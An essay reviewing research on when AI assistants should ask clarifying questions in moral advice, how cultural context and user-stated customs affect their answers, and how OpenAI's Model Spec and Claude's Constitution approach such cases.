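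The method worked fairly well by its own standard. For 44 per cent of the system's questions, human raters could think of both an answer that would support their judgment and one that would reverse it, compared with 34 per cent for a version trained without the reward and 37 per cent for a model that always asked "why". "Why" questions are usually about motives, so they might work less well in places where motives count for less. The crowdworkers who wrote the training questions seldom agreed on what to ask. Five of them wrote a question for each situation, and two or more wrote exactly the same one in only 10 per cent of situations.

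*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) took a related approach, generating circumstances instead of questions. Its dataset contains 1.2 million contexts and explanations showing what makes 116,000 actions more or less acceptable.

Other researchers have trained an AI assistant to choose better questions in a task outside ethics. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of pictures and rewarded an assistant for recovering them by asking. When 76 people used the trained assistant to recreate reference images, they got closer matches with fewer questions. This training needs a complete description to check the answers against, and none exists for a moral problem when people disagree about which details are relevant.

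### Filling the gaps without asking

Models often give advice when they could ask a question instead. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 short accounts of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a friend who hasn't repaid a debt. Of the 72 responses, 63 gave advice that assumed a reading the account didn't support. GPT-4o did this in 23 of 24, Gemini Flash in all 24 and Claude Opus in 16. Many responses included words such as "maybe" but still based their advice on one interpretation.

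The exact figure deserves caution because the models date from March 2025, one researcher did all the coding, and the standard was strict. In the debt case, Gemini recommended a gentle but direct conversation, which might be sensible whether the friend had forgotten the money or was avoiding the subject. Each model also had only one turn, so it could not have received an answer to any question it asked.

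Asking the user a question isn't always helpful. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists conditions that make a clarifying question worthwhile, and one is that the user can answer it. A user who wants help understanding why someone hasn't repaid them can't answer "Why hasn't he paid you back?", but they can answer "Have you reminded him?" Yuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant should consider what evidence is missing and which response would serve the user whatever the other person intended.

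A model's assumptions may also depend on the language of the conversation. In Powdthavee (2026), *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, six models judged stories in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Some stories concerned acts that may be more acceptable where institutions don't work, such as paying an official informally for a permit. One version stated that the institution had failed, and the other did not specify whether it had.

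Ratings differed more between languages when the story left the facts open than when it stated them, but this difference, the study's main planned comparison, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The open versions did vary significantly more between languages than a separate set of stories about private matters, such as deceiving a friend, while the explicit versions did not. Because the private stories also differ in subject, this is weak evidence that models fill in missing facts about officials differently in different languages. If they do, a Danish speaker and a Hindi speaker could get different advice without knowing that the model had made different assumptions. Asking whether people can get a permit without paying would make the assumption explicit.

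The models' answers varied least between languages when a story set family ties against merit. Powdthavee suggests that intuitions about nepotism are more stable across cultures, but the result shows only that the language hardly affected these models' answers.

### Guessing from hints

An assistant could ask users fewer questions by inferring their outlook from what they have already said. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 invented users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user accepted a random selection of their culture's values and rejected others, so one might defer to elders about medical treatment and another might not. The models read 18 earlier conversations that revealed these values indirectly, then answered health questions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's answers suited the user.

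| What the model received | Customs the user follows | Customs the user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations as well | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A statement of the user's customs | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The scores in the second column are much higher than those in the first, but the model scored 47.3 per cent there when it knew nothing about the user, because its standard advice happens to suit people who reject these customs. Recognising the hints is only part of the difficulty, since the model accommodated fewer than a quarter of the customs users followed even when it had a list of them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar gap in simpler matters, such as giving temperatures in Celsius to someone who shops at a French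 retailer.

The percentages are rough. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and marked the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on only 62 to 64 per cent of a sample. And a good short answer about a rash may leave out several of the user's customs.

A user who writes "Namaste" may well be Nepali, but the greeting doesn't reveal whether she thinks her father should choose her treatment. Even if an assistant guesses her background correctly, inferring her view from it is stereotyping, and she may never find out why she got the advice she did. If the assistant asks for her view, she can at least object to the question.

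*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains models to act on unstated customs. It rewards them for behaving suitably in scenes from 19 cultures, which raised one small model's score on the paper's own test from 3.27 to 3.69 out of 5. Because each scene calls for a definite choice and uses one custom as its reference, the training gives a model little reason to ask whether a particular person follows that custom. Not asking may do little harm when the custom concerns table manners, but it could do a lot when the custom concerns who controls a woman's medical care.

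### When a question is worth its cost

ClarifyDelphi's reward measures how far an answer could move the judgment. It leaves out how likely each answer is, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble the question causes. Decision theorists combine all of these in the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), an assistant asks only if asking is worth more than acting at once, after accounting for the trouble it causes. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which questioning stops when no remaining question is worth the trouble.

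Suppose a father has his adult son's wages paid into a family account and asks an assistant whether this is all right. The assistant can reassure him, warn him that he may be wronging his son, or first ask whether the son agreed. Based on the father's message, the assistant estimates a 0.7 chance that the son agreed. In arbitrary units, wrongly reassuring the father does 10 units of harm, wrongly warning him does 4, and asking does 0.5. Assume the father will answer truthfully.

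If the son's consent is decisive, the assistant should reassure the father if his son agreed and warn him if not. If the assistant doesn't ask, reassuring him has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 and warning him has an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so warning him is better. Asking removes the risk of error but has a loss of 0.5, so it reduces the expected loss by 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3.

If the family's decision is enough, the arrangement is acceptable whether or not the son agreed, so reassuring the father at once has a loss of 0 and asking first has a loss of 0.5.

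Now suppose the assistant thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. Reassuring the father is a mistake only if consent is decisive and the son didn't agree, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. The expected loss from warning him is 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.4. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should reassure him.

If the AI asks and learns that the son agreed, it can reassure the father without risk. If the son didn't agree, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5 from reassuring the father and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from warning him, so the AI should warn him. The son didn't agree in three cases out of ten, so the expected loss from error after asking is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Adding 0.5 for the question gives 1.1. The expected loss without asking is 1.5, so asking reduces it by 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4.

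| | Consent is decisive | Family's decision is enough | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure at once | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Warn at once | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Ask first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Saved by asking | 2.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if the assistant thinks there is more than about a 40% chance that consent is decisive. If it puts the chance below 29%, even learning that the son refused wouldn't change its advice. Whether a factual question is worth asking therefore depends on a moral view about which facts count, and an assistant whose developers never considered the second view would always ask.

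The assistant could also ask how the son and the rest of the family see such decisions, but only if the son didn't agree. If the answer settled which view was right, the expected loss would fall by 0.85, to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. But a father's report of local custom can't settle whether his son's consent matters morally, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

In tests on household tasks with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit. Wrong moral advice is harder to correct. The father can reply that his son never agreed, but he will do so only if he realises that this might matter.

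### Six things to ask about

Research on people's judgments suggests what an assistant might need to know. The table's wording is meant not to presuppose which side is right.

| Subject | Possible question | Why the answer may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | How are these people connected, and what do they usually do for each other? | Indians and Americans disagreed about whether duties to relatives depend on affection |
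| Role | Was anyone in charge or following instructions? | In Washington, Tokyo and Moscow, orders excused subordinates more than superiors |
| Agreement | Who agreed to this, and could anyone have refused? | Older people from four ethnic groups in Los Angeles disagreed about whether patients or families should decide |
| Age | How old is everyone, and how much did they understand? | Indians excused young children more readily than Americans did |
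| Knowledge | What did each person know and intend? | A mistaken belief was a strong excuse in Los Angeles and no excuse in Yasawa |
| Local expectation | What would people around you expect, and do you agree with them? | People in Bhubaneswar and Chicago judged a widow's meal differently, and people within one society may disagree too |

People asking for advice shouldn't have to answer all six questions. The father has already mentioned the relationship and that his son is an adult, so the assistant might ask only about agreement and, depending on the reply, local expectation. Pyatkin and colleagues found with ClarifyDelphi that the first two questions usually brought out the most important missing context.

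The second half of the last question matters as much as the first, because a Druze daughter may think her father's expectations unfair.

The table covers only facts that researchers have studied. An open question, such as "What else would the people around you want to know?", might bring out others, though the person asking for advice may leave out facts that seem too obvious to mention. The experiments behind the table measured judgments rather than the quality of advice, so they can't show that asking these questions would improve the advice.

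### Asking, or answering with an "if"

People often welcome questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people with health concerns valued an assistant that asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a comparison, 130 participants rated it more helpful than an ordinary model. But the participants were Americans who had volunteered to discuss their health, and the study excluded questions about mental health.

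Moral questions can be more intrusive than other clarifying questions. "Did your son agree?" may sound to the father like an accusation of theft. The assistant would also be asking him to disclose facts about someone who isn't there to object. A user who shares a phone with her husband may have good reason not to type an answer. The assistant should count these burdens when deciding whether to ask. If the two views are equally likely, the question about the son stops being worthwhile when the total burden reaches 0.9.

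The assistant could instead give a conditional answer: "If your son agreed freely, this is an ordinary family arrangement. If he didn't, he may have a serious complaint, although some families would say the decision is theirs." The father gets an answer at once and learns which fact could matter, without having to disclose it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) applies the same idea to ambiguous requests in general, with an answer for each of several interpretations.

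Conditional answers have two weaknesses. The father can choose whichever "if" suits him, although he could also answer a question falsely. The number of branches also grows quickly: six yes-or-no facts produce 64 combinations.

People seem to handle the same choice sensibly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When they couldn't tell what the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if there were four options and to ask if there were eight. In a second experiment, people were slightly more inclined to ask when a mistake would do serious damage, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. An assistant could similarly give a conditional answer when one or two facts are missing, and ask when more are missing or when following the wrong part of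 the answer could seriously hurt someone.

An AI can also give an answer while it asks its questions. One design that Sayres and colleagues tested shows the best answer so far in one column and the questions in another, so a user who doesn't want to say more still gets an answer.

People check an answer less carefully when the assistant has asked them questions first, which is a less obvious drawback of asking. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied, but spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 per cent of responses that broke one of their stated requirements, while the others accepted 39 per cent. They also accepted more of the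 correct responses (76 against 61 per cent), perhaps partly because the responses fitted their preferences better.

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60 per cent of the flawed responses when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it concerned something else. A father who has just answered a question about his son's consent may therefore be least critical of what the assistant tells him about consent. The assistant could counter this by stating its remaining assumptions, for example that the son could have refused without losing his home.

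## Which circumstances should change an AI's answer?

After a user answers an assistant's questions, the assistant has to decide which answers should change its response. Suppose a woman asks for help with a letter to her mother's hospital. Her mother is 74, clear-headed and has incurable cancer, and the family wants the doctors to tell her it is an infection. The daughter gives three reasons: her mother stopped eating for a week after some bad news last year, the daughter holds a legal power to make medical decisions for her, and families in their community always handle these things.

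The week without food is a fact about what happened, like "it was an accident" or "he hit me first". The legal power is a fact that sets the standard, because it affects what the daughter may decide and what she owes her mother. The custom is a fact about whether local people approve of such acts.

### What each kind of fact can do

Facts about what happened give an AI the strongest reason to change its answer. Self-defence and necessity reduce blame in almost every society, but societies disagree about mistakes and insanity, so an AI can't assume that every excuse has the same weight everywhere. Its main difficulty is that it hears only one side. A man who says his neighbour hit him first may be lying, which is a reason to doubt his account but not to treat self-defence as irrelevant.

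Facts that set the standard for judging someone can count for or against the person who mentions them. In Washington, Tokyo and Moscow, an order excused a superior less than it excused a subordinate. Similarly, a guardian may choose a child's school without asking anyone, but if she spends the child's inheritance on herself, she does something worse than a stranger who did the same. An assistant should therefore consider what a position allows and requires, and not treat the title as permission. Powers like the daughter's usually take effect only when the patient can no longer decide for herself. The daughter's mother still can, so the power gives the letter little support.

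A wrongdoer's own belief that he was doing right did not excuse him in any of ten societies, but an authority's approval made judgments significantly milder in four of seven. The two results are compatible if people treat a leader's opinion as a sign that he knows something they don't, and the wrongdoer's opinion as merely his own. Participants in the study of authorities rated the same act twice, which may have suggested to them that their answer should change, but most responses still did not soften.

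Approval by itself is therefore a weak reason to change a verdict, but it can be a sign of stronger reasons. Suppose the traders at a market all let passers-by taste a grape without asking. A visitor who takes one steals nothing, because the traders, who bear the loss, accept the custom. If everybody approved except the traders, he would be stealing. A custom may also excuse someone who grew up with it and never heard an objection, even if the act is still wrong. So when a user says "everyone here does this", it helps to know who "everyone" is. The daughter's community may include many patients who want their children to shield them, or the approval may come mainly from the children.

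### Four policies for one letter

A developer could write one list of defeaters and apply it to every user. Suppose the list allows doctors to withhold a diagnosis only if the patient has said she would rather not know or is unable to decide. The assistant would refuse to write the letter, but might offer to write one asking the doctor to find out how much the mother wants to be told. This policy protects people who never speak to the assistant, since relatives can't remove the protection by describing a custom. But the list would reflect the views of whoever wrote it. American doctors went from hiding cancer diagnoses to disclosing them within twenty years, and a list that followed medical opinion would have reversed just as fast. A list of defeaters that nearly all societies accept, such as self-defence, would be less partisan, but it wouldn't help the assistant decide whether to write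 the letter.

The assistant could instead adopt the defeaters of the user's culture, and write the letter if people in the daughter's community generally think the family should decide. The mother has lived in that community too and may expect her children to spare her the news, in which case a refusal would impose a stranger's idea of her interests on her. But communities are divided. Older Korean Americans in Los Angeles were almost evenly split over telling a patient that she has cancer, so an assistant that followed the majority would overrule nearly half of them. People disadvantaged by a custom may also have had little say in it.

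Another policy is to follow the defeaters that the individual user endorses. This avoids guessing someone's morality from her nationality, and it works well when the user bears the consequences. If the mother wanted her children to receive the results and decide for her, the assistant could help her tell the hospital so, even if the assistant's developers would choose differently for themselves. But the daughter is deciding for somebody else, and her sincerity alone doesn't excuse a harm to her mother. The assistant could instead follow the defeaters that the mother endorses, but this assumes that the patient should have the final say, which the relatives dispute.

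Finally, the assistant could show how the answer depends on the list of morally relevant facts. It would explain that the letter wrongs the mother if her own wishes are decisive, and may be acceptable if the family's decision is enough. The daughter would learn that her request rests on a disputed assumption, and could raise it with her relatives. But the explanation doesn't settle whether the assistant should write the letter she asked for. Somebody must also choose which lists to show. Few developers would include one that gives the mother's wishes no weight because she is a woman, and leaving it out is a moral judgment.

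| Policy | What happens to the letter | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| One list for everyone | The assistant refuses and offers a different letter | The mother has said she doesn't want to know |
| The culture's list | The assistant writes it | The community turns out to expect disclosure |
| The user's list | The assistant writes it | The daughter changes her mind |
| Show the dependence | The assistant explains the disagreement, and the policy leaves the letter undecided | A further rule about when to act on a disputed view |

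### The person who isn't in the conversation

Suppose that evening the mother asks the same assistant why she is seeing a cancer specialist about an infection. If the assistant follows each user's own list of morally relevant facts, it will help her uncover what it helped her daughter hide. Helping both sides can be acceptable, as when a law firm has clients who may want opposite things from the courts. But in court each side has someone to speak for it, whereas the mother doesn't know there is anything to dispute. A useful check on any answer is whether the assistant could defend it to the person it affects most if that person read the conversation.

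Other people have interests too. The nurses would have to keep up the story about the infection, and a brother who lives abroad may not know about the plan.

A developer can use different policies for different kinds of circumstance. A shared list is easiest to defend for facts about what happened, such as whether someone acted in self-defence. Judgments about roles require local knowledge, because the duties of a headman or an eldest son vary from place to place. The user's own outlook deserves the most weight when any harm would fall only on her. The experiments alone do not establish these claims.

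In the daughter's case, I think the assistant should decline to write the story about an infection and offer to write a different letter. The letter would tell the doctor about the week without food, say that the family wants to be involved, and ask him to find out how much the mother wants to know and from whom. The custom is a good reason to ask her, because it makes her more likely to prefer leaving things to her children. This plan isn't neutral, because the mother's answer would prevail over her family's. The question may also frighten her, since she can guess from it that her results are bad. I still think the doctor should ask, because she can decline to hear the details, and believing she has an infection would keep her from choosing how to spend her last months.

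### When a user describes a custom

A policy of adopting the user's culture works only if the model can recognise a false claim about that culture. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,261 short scenes set in 75 countries, based on published profiles of each country's customs. In one scene, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the profile, hosts there do not open presents straight away. The researchers asked three models for advice and varied what the prompt stated. The table shows how often the advice fitted the profile.

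| What the prompt stated besides the scene | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

All three models answered less accurately when given a false claim than when given no information at all. Llama and Gemma still held the relevant knowledge, however. Arif and colleagues took scenes that each of these two models had answered correctly when given only the country, added the false claim, and then blocked the model's internal access to the words of the claim. Blocking access raised Llama's correct answers from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent and Gemma's from 17.6 to 85.7 per cent.

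The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false custom. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, at most 7.5 per cent of any model's answers were correct. When the user expressed doubt about it, 43.2 per cent of Llama's answers were correct, 59.5 per cent of Gemma's and 91.0 per cent of Qwen's. So a daughter who pastes in a paragraph from a website about family decisions may get more agreement than one who writes "my aunt says families here always decide, but I'm not sure", even if the custom is the same.

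The models were fairly small and answered in English, and larger ones may resist false claims better. Many of the scenes also concern manners, where little is at stake. A claim counted as false if it contradicted the country's profile, but families within a country differ, so the daughter could be right about her own community even if her claim counted as false.

That becomes a problem when developers try to fix the fault. Arif and colleagues first trained the models on good answers to prompts that named only the country. The models learned more about the customs but became even worse at resisting false claims. When the training also included examples that corrected a false custom, the models' accuracy when given a false claim rose to between 85 and 93 per cent, even for eight countries left out of the training. But they did five to seven points worse than before when the stated custom was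 true. They also became less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scene. If the mother really had asked her family to keep the diagnosis from her, a model trained this way might disregard her request because patients in her country usually want to know. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss people who describe a real custom of their own community.

### Letting the model choose the moral theory

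A developer could also let the model decide which moral considerations suit a case. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives models a list of 37 "grounds", mostly moral theories and ways of reasoning, such as rights, duties, the interests of everyone affected, and methods for handling moral uncertainty. The model selects the grounds that fit the situation, then reasons from them in the user's language.

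The main test has 1,852 situations in Chinese, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Each describes characters with particular values, and the model must say whether an act is acceptable to one of them. In one situation, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 trees, and their chief thought they could all keep the wood. He later blamed miscommunication. The character values both ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer to whether punishing the chief is acceptable is "ambiguous". A small model selected ten grounds but explicitly used only two, both about upholding standards. It gave too little weight to the chief's excuse and approved the punishment.

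Averaged over three sets of dilemmas, instructing models to select grounds raised one model's accuracy score by 0.8 points out of 100 and lowered two others' scores by 0.5 and 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers. After this training, models using the same procedure scored 4.2, 3.0 and 0.6 points higher than the original models.

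The choice of grounds seems to account for only part of this. When the researchers replaced one model's selection with random grounds, its score fell by only 2 points in Hindi, Korean and Malay, and by less in the other languages. The selection also varied between runs of the same model, with agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people who described the same letter could therefore get answers based on different theories.

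Lee and colleagues found that the most helpful ground differed between languages, and they interpret this as a reflection of real cultures. In Spanish, for example, it was authority based on relationships, which they connect with the closeness of Latin American families. This interpretation is hard to accept on the present evidence, because comparing 37 grounds across six languages could produce some large differences by chance, and it is easy to think of a cultural explanation afterwards. It also fits poorly with another of their results. Training in Korean improved performance in Hindi and the reverse, but Korean and Chinese barely helped each other, although Lee and colleagues group both cultures as Confucian. They conclude that this transfer follows similarities between languages, not cultures.

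MET also combines two of the policies. It uses the user's language as a proxy for culture when it selects grounds, so it treats a teenager in Madrid and a grandmother in Lima alike. But its test scores answers against the values of an individual character. Higher scores therefore show that a model follows a person's stated outlook better, not that it has found the right outlook for a culture. Even a good selection of grounds would not settle the daughter's question, because a model that selects "rights" must still decide whether the right belongs to her mother or to the family.

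### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, where it publishes its intended rules for its models. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

A new section of the Spec covers context such as memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. So if OpenAI's model remembered where the daughter's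 family came from, it should not assume, without saying so, that she wants to hide the diagnosis.

Under this section, the model should also keep information in its proper setting. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. The mother's diagnosis is a harder case. If the daughter asked for help with a birthday card to her mother, the same rule would seem to keep the cancer out of it, even though the private information is the mother's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example supports that complaint, since hardly anyone thinks the colleagues are entitled to the news.

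One of the Spec's five central values, "care," applies to people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The mother is clearly affected, but her community's social norm may be to protect her from the news while her doctors' professional norm is to tell her. An instruction to follow relevant norms doesn't settle which one to follow.

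Other parts of the Spec favour the user's own view. It warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, for example that the mother may find out and stop trusting her family, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user for an ethical justification, although future smokers have no part in the conversation.

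The March document describes a small set of hard rules that users can't override, mainly against catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision did not fundamentally change this order of authority. OpenAI's approach is therefore closest to following the user's list of defeaters within a short list that applies to everyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow this approach.

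Anthropic published its equivalent for its model Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and it plays a central part in Claude's training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Each approach has a weakness in a case like the daughter's. Rules about whose instructions prevail are easier for outsiders to check, but the mother has given no instructions. A model that relies on character can consider what honesty and kindness towards the mother require without a rule that mentions her. But people disagree about whether telling a dying woman the truth is kind, so the model's answer will depend on whose idea of kindness it has learned.
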